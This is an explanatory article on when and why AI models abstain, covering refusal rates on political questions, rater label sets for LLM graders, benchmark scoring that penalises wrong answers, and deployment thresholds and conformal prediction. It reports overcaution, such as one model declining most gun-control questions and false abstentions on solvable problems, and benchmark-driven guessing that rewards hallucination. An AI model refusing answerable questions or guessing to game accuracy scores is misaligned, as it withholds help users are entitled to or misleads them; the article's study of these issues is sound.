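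Whether a model declines to answer can depend on who trained it. In *MillStone* (2025), which prompts models to take a stance on controversial issues, Claude Opus 4 declined 83.3% of the time on gun control and 74.4% on reparations for slavery, while the other models declined 0.2% of the time on average. Opus 4 surely had enough information about gun control to form an answer, and the researchers suspect that it learned in training to avoid such questions.

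How often a model declines also depends on the wording and language of the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss referendums. Gemini declined 98% of the questions when they were brief and in German, 13% when they came with full context, and 54% in Romansh, a minority language. On a separate Swiss questionnaire for voters, the researchers excluded four models that had declined more than a quarter of the questions. This is a common way to handle missing answers, but the resulting average describes only models that usually take a position.

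### What a single label hides

The same loss occurs when people label text. Suppose ten raters read a joke about violence. Their instructions don't cover such jokes, so each rater thinks "safe" and "unsafe" are both defensible. The form accepts only one label, and all ten pick "unsafe", perhaps because missing a threat seems worse than flagging a joke. The record shows full agreement, just as it would for a clear threat. Hiring more raters won't reveal the difference if they settle the doubt in the same way.

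If the form instead lets raters mark every label they find acceptable, the joke gets ten marks for "safe" and ten for "unsafe", while the threat gets ten for "unsafe" alone. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call these sets of acceptable labels response sets. With two labels, their model of a forced choice comes down to one equation:

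share labelled "unsafe" = share who accept only "unsafe" + (share who accept both × chance that they pick "unsafe" when forced).

For the joke, this is 0 + (1 × 1) = 1. For the threat, it is 1 + 0 = 1. A mixed record is just as ambiguous. If 70% of raters choose "unsafe", the other 30% may firmly disagree with them. Or 40% may accept only "unsafe" while 60% accept both labels and split evenly between them, in which case nobody thinks "unsafe" is wrong.

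Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced labels reveal the response sets only if the form has an option for every combination of labels. Here a third option, "maybe", would be enough if the instructions told raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. Otherwise, some raters might use it for messages they didn't understand.

### How forced labels change which grader looks best

Companies increasingly use language models to grade other models' outputs, and they often choose a grader by how well its labels match those of human raters.

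| | Label when forced | All acceptable labels |
|---|---|---|
| The ten raters | unsafe | safe, unsafe |
| Grader A | safe | safe, unsafe |
| Grader B | unsafe | unsafe |

On forced labels, Grader B agrees with the raters and Grader A does not. But Grader A has the same response set as the raters and differs only in which label it picks when forced to choose. This matters when someone uses the grader to filter messages. A children's app might block every message that could reasonably count as unsafe, so it would block the joke under either grader's response set or the raters'. A forum for adults might block only messages that nobody could reasonably call safe. It would allow the joke under the raters' response set or Grader A's, but block it under Grader B's.

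The researchers tested how often this changes the choice of grader, using nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks that covered qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They measured how well each grader's decisions to allow or block an output matched people's decisions, and how well it estimated the share of outputs with a given quality. Graders chosen by their agreement with forced labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

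In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxic comments with forced labels, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small was the best grader, and Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

These losses depend on how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The researchers had to assume this probability because the existing human data contained only forced labels. They tried a range of values taken from the models, which had answered every item ten times under each kind of instruction. The probability varied widely between models, from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries, for example. The results therefore show how much a forced label could mislead if people vary as much as the models do, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

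Forced labels and response sets led to the same choice of grader on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Comparing the full spread of forced labels, instead of only the most common one, worked nearly as well as using response sets until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. A company that already has a large set of forced labels need not start again, because collecting both kinds of label for 100 items was almost as good as having response sets for everything.

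### Ties between two answers

Many graders compare two replies and name the better one. Suppose Model X always writes longer replies than Model Y, and in 100 comparisons X's reply is better 30 times, Y's is better 10 times, and the other 60 pairs are equally good. A grader that must name a winner and picks the longer reply when the two are equal will score this 90 to 10 for Model X. With a tie option, the result is 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties. Both results put Model X ahead, but only the second shows that users would usually notice no difference. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a "tie" option, again with a clear rule for when to use it.

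Running a grader several times can reveal some uncertainty that a single stored verdict hides. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that graders' scores varied between runs and, in the worst cases, were almost arbitrary. But repetition won't reveal uncertainty if the grader settles every tie the same way, for example by always picking the longer reply.

### "No opinion" in surveys of people

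Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it lets people without an opinion say so, while others think it encourages people who have an opinion to skip the effort of working it out, which researchers call satisficing. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested these views with nine experiments in three household surveys. The option appealed most to the least educated respondents. It reduced the number of usable answers without making the remaining ones any better, which favours the second view, and many survey organisations now leave it out.

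Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice online with 4,810 Americans. Each respondent got eight questions on policies such as abortion and the minimum wage and could skip any of them, but only half saw a "don't know" option. Those who saw it gave no opinion 15% of the time. The others skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05%, so permission to skip is a poor substitute for an explicit "don't know" option.

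The effect was largest for the federal estate tax, a tax on inheritances. When respondents couldn't answer "don't know", a majority wanted to abolish it. When they could, 38.5% did so, more than chose either side. One respondent, who had that option the first time the question was asked but not the second, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

Among people who gave an opinion, however, the balance between support and opposition moved by an average of only one percentage point, which could be chance. The "don't know" option mattered mainly for people who knew little about politics. When they had to choose, they split almost evenly on the estate tax, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. This is what one would expect if some of them had been picking at random. The pattern appeared on most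 questions, but not on three, including vaccine mandates. Each view therefore seems right about some people and some subjects.

Elkjær and Wlezien mention a third explanation. Berinsky found in 2004 that some people say "don't know" to avoid giving a socially unacceptable answer, for example about racial integration.

### What a neutral answer from a model means

Some evidence on models fits the view that neutral answers are honest. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 political propositions when only the wording changed, so a neutral answer on those would not have hidden a stable position. In the study by Mahajan and colleagues, the models' abstract preferences matched their choices better once neutral answers had filtered out the weak preferences.

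Other results suggest that models can choose a neutral option even when they lean toward one answer. In the social-bias tests, models leaned the same way whether or not they could decline. Many models gave mostly neutral answers to the dilemmas when they could, but their forced choices followed their stated values fairly well, which random picks would not do. This resembles the pattern that satisficing predicts in people, but none of these studies tested whether declining saves a model effort.

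Training explains the largest differences better than ignorance or effort, neither of which is likely to make one model decline 83.3% of questions about gun control when others almost never decline. Gemini also declined less often in Romansh than in German, although it has probably seen far less Romansh text. A model that has learned to avoid political questions is most like Berinsky's respondents, who had an answer but avoided giving it. Offering the option to decline may also lead models to use it, as it seemed to on the logic problems.

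A neutral answer can have any of these causes, so a tester has to try several wordings of the question with a neutral option and several without. If the model's forced answers stay on one side, it probably leans that way even when it picks the neutral option. If they change sides with the wording, they are weak evidence about the model, and the share of neutral answers is the more useful result.

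## Scoring tests so that guessing does not pay

When a question has a right answer, the scoring of the test determines whether a model does better to guess or to decline. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when p exceeds the confidence threshold:

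t = L / (1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Confidence threshold (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With L = 3, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.20 points, so it should abstain. The usual source for this rule is C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern-recognition machines that can reject a case instead of classifying it.

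A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving nothing for a wrong answer and t points for an abstention, which is three quarters of a point at a threshold of 75%.

Some standardised tests for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks to discourage blind guessing, as OpenAI notes. On a question with four options, the classical correction for guessing deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer. This sets the threshold for answering at 25% confidence, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. But a student who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right and still gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing. A cautious student who leaves 18 questions of this kind blank can expect to score two points less than a classmate who knows as much but guesses. The penalty therefore makes the score depend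 on willingness to take risks as well as on knowledge.

A penalty can change how people guess only if they know about it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that students adjust their guessing to a grading system they know, whereas testers have traditionally penalized models for errors without telling the models about the penalty.

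### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

In a test that counts only right answers, L and the threshold are both zero, so even a wild guess scores higher on average than an abstention. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench is scored differently. Language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

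Training on text makes some false answers likely, and Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores discourage developers from removing them. A method that replaces doubtful answers with abstentions removes false answers, but it also removes the few doubtful answers that were right. Accuracy falls, so a developer who chooses methods by accuracy will reject the method. The researchers doubt that separate hallucination tests can solve this, because popular leaderboards rarely include them, and they want the main benchmarks to change instead.

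OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much a model's score depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are scores calculated from them with the scoring rule, in points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
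| Score at L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score at L = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score at L = 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking. At L = 1, both models score below zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question. To score above zero, a model would have to be right on more than 50% of the questions it answered. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% and o4-mini on 24%.

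Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, then repeated it with an instruction that only right answers would count and the model should always guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

The instruction cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini declined from 63.2% to 1.5%, but raised its share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the previously declined questions right, so declining them was better whenever a wrong answer lost more than about a tenth of a point. These abstentions were much better justified than those on the true/false logic problems, where models got about two thirds of the declined questions right when they had to answer.

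### Telling the model the penalty

An open rubric is a test question that states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. A tester can use it to ask for a best guess on one run and caution on the next, and see whether the model adjusts. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding these scoring instructions to existing benchmarks instead of writing new benchmarks.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered with and without a simple check against hallucination. For the check, the model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know". The table shows points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it.

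| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When models were scored by accuracy alone, the check made every one of them look worse. It looked helpful when the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, even if the prompt did not mention the penalty. Most of the incentive to adopt the check therefore comes from penalizing errors, which a tester can do without stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

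Stating the rule also raised all four models' scores at L = 1 by 3 to 20 points, even without the check, so the models evidently used the information. It removed the conflict with accuracy too (third column), but the procedure there was different. The prompt told the models never to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers where the check would otherwise have returned "I don't know". The small gains in that column come from having two attempts, so they don't show that abstaining more leaves accuracy intact.

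The models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose from 0% to 50%, 75% and 90%, with one exception, but they still overestimated how likely their answers were to be right. Without the check, all four scored below zero at the 75% and 90% thresholds (L = 3 and L = 9), so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that the model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9, despite instructions to answer only when it was at least that likely to be right.

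### Abstaining without following the rule

A model may also decline many questions regardless of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each saved at three stages of training, so they are more alike than twelve unrelated models. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, and in half of the tests Moon added a line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions that the models declined.

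| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models declined about nine questions in ten even when a 51% chance of being right was enough to answer, so a tester who tried only the 75% threshold might conclude that they had understood the rule when they had not adjusted to it.

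Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Without the added line, stating the 75% rule as a deduction for errors led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Permission to abstain with no threshold led to 55%.

A model follows the rule if it answers exactly when its own estimate of being right exceeds t. Testers can't observe that estimate directly, but they can check two consequences of the rule. If the estimate doesn't depend on the stated threshold, raising the threshold should never increase the number of questions answered, and a model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one. Moon found violations of both. Without the added line, the share of questions the models declined was 5.5 percentage points lower at a 90% threshold than at 50%. Depending on the model, no fixed estimate could explain the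 decisions across thresholds for between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions.

With the line, such reversals were rare, and low confidence could explain the flat abstention rate. A model whose confidence was below 50% on nearly every question would correctly decline nearly all of them at every threshold. The released version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions at 50%. It would have been right on 32% of those, so very low confidence was not unreasonable, but it failed to separate the questions it could answer from the rest. A ceiling on abstention can't fully explain the flat rate either, because four other models declined only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% added at most 3.4 percentage points.

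Moon then showed each model its own answer, gave the probability that it was correct and asked whether to submit it under the stated rule, so the model did not have to estimate that probability itself. At a probability of 70%, for instance, a model should submit the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the twelve models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt posed the choice without any question or answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely changed how often they declined when they had to judge their own answers.

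The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues responded to the threshold, while Moon's small models did not. Model strength probably explains part of this difference, since in three families the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. But strong models don't follow stated thresholds reliably. Moon cites two examples. In RiskEval, a 2026 study, the abstention rate barely changed as the stated penalty grew. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%, although its confidence helped predict which ones it declined.

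Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. Afterwards it answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer more than 90% of questions again. Moon used only one training method and mainly one model, so better training may well work better.

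The measured abstention rate depends on how abstentions are counted, because models often expressed doubt somewhere in a reply without declining to answer in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, a grader that read the whole reply counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for a declared abstention in the first sentence counted 1%.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

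If a model does not apply the threshold itself, ordinary software can apply it. In Moon's version, the program first asks the model for an answer without letting it decline. In a new conversation, it then asks the model whether that answer is correct and records the probability the model assigns to the option meaning "correct". This raw probability is unreliable, so the program uses questions with known answers to convert it into an estimated chance that the answer is right. It releases the original answer only if that chance exceeds t.

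This makes the system follow the threshold by design, since raising t can only reduce the number of answers released. The table compares this method with the added line, using results averaged over the same twelve models and 500 questions.

| Threshold | Answered with the added line | Of these, right | Answered with the external threshold | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
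| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 50%, the external threshold scored clearly higher for all twelve models because it released many more answers, and enough of them were correct to raise the score. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90% it was tiny. Changing the grades of two or three replies per model would have erased the advantage at both levels.

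Moon had converted the raw figures using labelled answers to questions like those in the test. The method failed when the questions changed. After conversion based on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it released 29% of answers on PopQA, which asks about both well-known and obscure subjects, at a threshold of 75%. It scored worse than both always abstaining and the added line. The same raw figure probably meant a lower chance of being right on the obscure subjects. After conversion based on PopQA, the method was too cautious on TriviaQA, though it still beat the added line at 50%. A developer therefore needs labelled questions like the ones the system will receive. In a separate test at 75%, 100 labelled questions were too few for OLMo 3 7B to beat always abstaining, and 200 were just enough.

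### A leaderboard that charges for errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has penalised wrong answers in one of its benchmarks since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores zero.

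At first, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low rate of wrong answers, while models from OpenAI and xAI ranked high mainly because they got more answers right.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. The test now has 3,000 questions. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 in a year isn't due to an easier test.

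Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Readers can use the published scores and rates to estimate how the two models' answers divide and how the models would compare under other penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Score at L = 0 | about 59 | 68 |
| Score at L = 1 (published) | 54 | 46 |
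| Score at L = 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. A user who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable, while Gemini is better for someone who will act on the answers without checking them.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right, including abstentions and partial answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it gets at most about 48% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that the lowest rate on the earlier version of the benchmark, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. A model that knows little can still reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly all the questions it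 doesn't get right.

This hallucination rate can get worse when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines five. Its rate is 25/30, or 83%. If it learns the answers to the five questions it declined, it gets 75 right and 25 wrong, and its rate rises to 25/25, or 100%, although it makes no new mistakes.

The distinction matters because accuracy and the hallucination rate both count towards the company's main index of model intelligence. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. In the example, the model's points from these two measures would fall from 7.8 to 7.5, while its net score would rise from 45 to 50. Kalai and colleagues asked for errors to be included in main indexes, but using the net score would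 have been a safer way to do it.

### Objections to penalties

Choosing a fixed penalty means judging how much harm a wrong answer does, which depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false figure for the capacity of a lift. If the penalty doesn't match the harm, an overconfident or overcautious model can outscore one that judges its uncertainty well. They consider L = 1 better than no penalty but not right for every purpose. With open rubrics, a tester doesn't have to choose one value and can state several in turn.

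But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users hardly ever state a threshold. A test without a stated threshold is closer to ordinary use, and with suitable scoring it could measure whether a model can infer how serious an error would be without being told. Moon's results add to this concern, because a low score under an open rubric may come from missing knowledge, poor judgment of confidence or failure to apply the instruction. A score of zero is just as ambiguous, because a model can get it by declining every question.

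A test that scores only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions also has no category for a partial abstention such as "I would guess 1912", so the grader has to count it as either an answer or a full abstention.

Strict penalties also magnify errors in the answer key. If 2% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 98 without a penalty, 92 at L = 3 and 80 at L = 9. A benchmark needs a much more accurate key to be usable at a threshold of 90%.

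Artificial Analysis (2026) takes another approach in version 2 of its Decision Index, released in November 2026. The index is mainly for models that choose from a fixed list and give a probability for every option, so the scorer can apply the threshold itself. Let p be the probability of the chosen option, and let c be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a threshold t below p, the model answers and earns c. For a threshold above p, it passes the question on and earns t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this gives:

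average score = c × p + (1 − p²) / 2.

Multiplied by 100, this equals the formula that Artificial Analysis publishes. A model that gives its answer a probability of 90% scores 99.5 points if it is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. At 50%, it scores 87.5 or 37.5. Exaggerating confidence lowers the average score. A model that is right half the time averages 62.5 points if it reports 50% and 54.5 if it reports 90%.

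The method needs no penalty in the prompt and does not depend on whether the model can follow a threshold. The wording of the option to decline can still affect the probabilities, so the company uses ten phrasings of it in two of the index's tests.

Averaging across thresholds still involves a choice about harm, because it gives thresholds below 50% as much weight as those above. A hospital that would act only on answers at least 95% likely to be right would care about a small part of that range. It would learn more from the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, because it could apply its own penalty to them. Those shares describe how the model behaved under one prompt, so the hospital would still have to rerun the test with the instructions it intends to use.

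## Running a restricted system: checks, thresholds and handover to people

A developer who deploys a restricted model has to decide which answers the software may act on and what happens to the other cases. The developer needs to test the system on inputs that contain the answer and inputs that don't, set a confidence threshold, assign someone to handle the cases the model declines, and check the results for as long as the system runs.

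### Testing with paired inputs

A release test should contain pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the answer is present. For the support tickets, the developer can take 100 tickets with transcripts, have someone record the customer's mood in each, and make a copy of each ticket without the sentences that reveal it. The system should return the mood for the original and "insufficient evidence" for the edited copy. It is guessing if it returns a mood for both, and too cautious if it declines both.

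A perfect result on 100 pairs shows only that the system probably invents a mood for fewer than 3% of incomplete tickets. At a rate of 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake.

The pairs should cover every language the system will receive. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. It found that, with a prompt designed to make them watch for unsolvable problems, the multilingual models caught these about equally often in all three languages but declined more of the solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. A false-abstention rate measured only in English would have been too low.

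Leaving incomplete cases out of the test can make a system look better than it is. Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, trained software to code Canadian injury records. When they removed codes such as "unknown" from the data, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 95.3% on whether the injury happened indoors, and from 79.8% to 92.4% on whether the patient used safety equipment. Patients will still leave out these details, so the lower figures are closer to what the software would achieve in use. But accuracy on the type of vehicle fell from 98.8% to 84.9%, probably because most injuries involve no vehicle, which is easy to predict.

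### Choosing a threshold from the error curve

Selective prediction means letting a system answer only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. Researchers measure the result by coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Raising the threshold usually lowers both. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with formalising this trade-off in 2010, building on Chow's earlier rule for rejecting cases.

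To see the trade-off, the developer runs the system on labelled cases without letting it decline, counts the errors that would remain at each threshold, and plots error against coverage. The table shows five points on an invented curve for 1,000 tickets. The last column gives a weighted total that counts each wrong answer as five handovers and assumes the person who takes over is always right.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Error among answers | Cost, in handovers |
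|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 1,250 |
| 50% | 800 | 128 | 16% | 840 |
| 70% | 600 | 54 | 9% | 670 |
| 90% | 400 | 16 | 4% | 680 |
| 97% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 820 |

The first 200 handovers prevent 122 wrong answers, but the last 200 prevent only 12. With these costs, a handover is worthwhile when the answer has more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so the best threshold is 80%, which falls between the two rows with the lowest total cost. The formula for test scores gives the same threshold with L = 4, because a right answer saves the cost of one handover, while a wrong answer has a net cost of four handovers (five for the error, minus the one saved).

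Ordinary software can then apply the threshold, as in Moon's experiments, but it needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. How well a score does this can vary greatly from one set of questions to another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a score based on the average probability of the answer's tokens with one obtained by asking the model to check its own answer. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the self-check lowered error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on school science questions. On questions about common misconceptions, it lowered error only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while using the total log-probability of the answer lowered it to 37.5%. A developer therefore has to draw the curve with cases from the service itself.

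For a fair comparison, methods should also be compared at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues. In the invented example, the same system has an error rate of 16% or 9% depending on how much it answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports error at 80% and 90% coverage. These figures are more useful to a developer than a summary of the whole curve, because a service runs at one point on it.

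Handing the least confident answers to reviewers may still leave most of the errors. In a simulation from *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, a model made 222 errors in 1,000 medical predictions. The system deferred 235 predictions, of which 34.5% were wrong, compared with 18.4% of the rest. If reviewers corrected 80% of the deferred errors, 157 errors would remain. Deferring 235 predictions at random would leave about 180 errors.

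### Asking twice

Some services do not reveal the model's probabilities. *Second Guess* can still be used with them because it needs only the model's answers. It asks each question a second time with "I don't know" among the options, and withholds any answer that changes. The method was tested on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. The table combines all 1,600 results.

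| First answer | Kept | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 807 | 149 |
| Wrong | 322 | 322 |

The method withheld half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. About 71% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 60% of all the first answers. The failure rate, which includes both wrong answers kept and right answers withheld, fell from 40.3% to 29.4%. Asking the models to check their own answers lowered it from 40.3% to 32.6%.

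The models chose "I don't know" in only 32 of the 471 withheld cases. In the other 439 they switched to a different answer, so the method mostly detects unstable answers. The new option went into a random position, which alone could have changed some choices. The comparison did not include asking twice with only the order of the options changed, so the extra option may not be necessary.

The method helped less when models were more accurate. Qwen3-4B got 86% of a set of common-sense questions right, and the method did not change its failure rate. Llama 3.1 8B, which got 32% of a set of graduate-level questions right, improved the most, but 59% of the answers it kept were still wrong. The models answered without writing any reasoning first. Each set had 100 questions, so any single result could be off by nearly 10 percentage points. These results don't establish whether the method would help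 a much larger model.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces one forced answer with a set of possible answers. The set is larger when the model is less confident. The method needs a probability for every option and labelled cases for calibration.

Suppose the developer has 99 labelled tickets and wants the right mood to be in the set at least 90% of the time. For each ticket, the program takes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right mood, so a high score means that the right answer looked unlikely. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the one at this position:

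(n + 1) × (1 − α) = 100 × 0.90 = 90,

where n is the number of labelled tickets and α is the permitted rate of misses. If the result isn't a whole number, the program rounds it up. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. From then on, the program returns every mood with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives "frustrated" 0.62, "neutral" 0.30 and "satisfied" 0.08, the set contains "frustrated" and "neutral".

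*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a set with one label as a confident prediction, a set with several as uncertainty, and an empty set as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify. The set cannot be empty with these three moods, because one of them always has a probability of at least a third, but it can be empty with twelve categories. Software could act on single-label sets and send the rest to a person, who would have fewer options to consider.

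The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), this guarantee holds for any scoring method and any distribution of data, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable when their order carries no information, for example when they are all drawn at random from the same source.

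The guarantee covers all the tickets together, not the single-label sets separately. Suppose that half of 1,000 tickets get one label and half get all three. A 90% guarantee permits 100 misses, and they could all fall among the 500 single-label sets, because the three-label sets always include the right mood. The software would then act on 500 answers, 20% of them wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

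The 90% guarantee is also an average, so it doesn't apply to each kind of case separately. The rate may be above 90% for easy tickets and much lower for hard ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) explains that calibrating within each class gives a guarantee for each class. This requires enough labelled cases of every class.

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases, for example after a product launch brings in different complaints. A new prompt or model also requires fresh calibration, because the old scores no longer describe the system. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new one, which kept the prediction sets closer to their target coverage when subjects changed. If every calibration ticket had a transcript, the guarantee doesn't cover tickets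 without one. The labels must include "insufficient evidence", and the calibration set must contain examples of it.

A related method, conformal risk control, sets a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, counting only the questions the system answers. This is closer to what most services need. However, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that the standard version broke its error limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of questions changed. Separate thresholds for subjects and difficulty levels eliminated the violations for two of three models on school science questions, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

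### What a handover costs

Suppose 10,000 tickets arrive and 1,200 of them lack the information needed to judge the customer's mood. Without an escape value, the model invents a mood for all 1,200. With one, it declines 90% of them, which prevents 1,080 invented moods. It also declines 5% of the other 8,800 tickets, which adds 440 needless handovers. That makes 1,520 handovers in total, so the escape value saves money if an invented mood costs the company more than about 1.4 times as much as a handover (1,520/1,080).

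More generally, let u be the share of tickets that lack the information, d the share of those that the model declines, and f the false-abstention rate. The break-even cost of an invention, in handovers, is:

1 + (1 − u) × f / (u × d).

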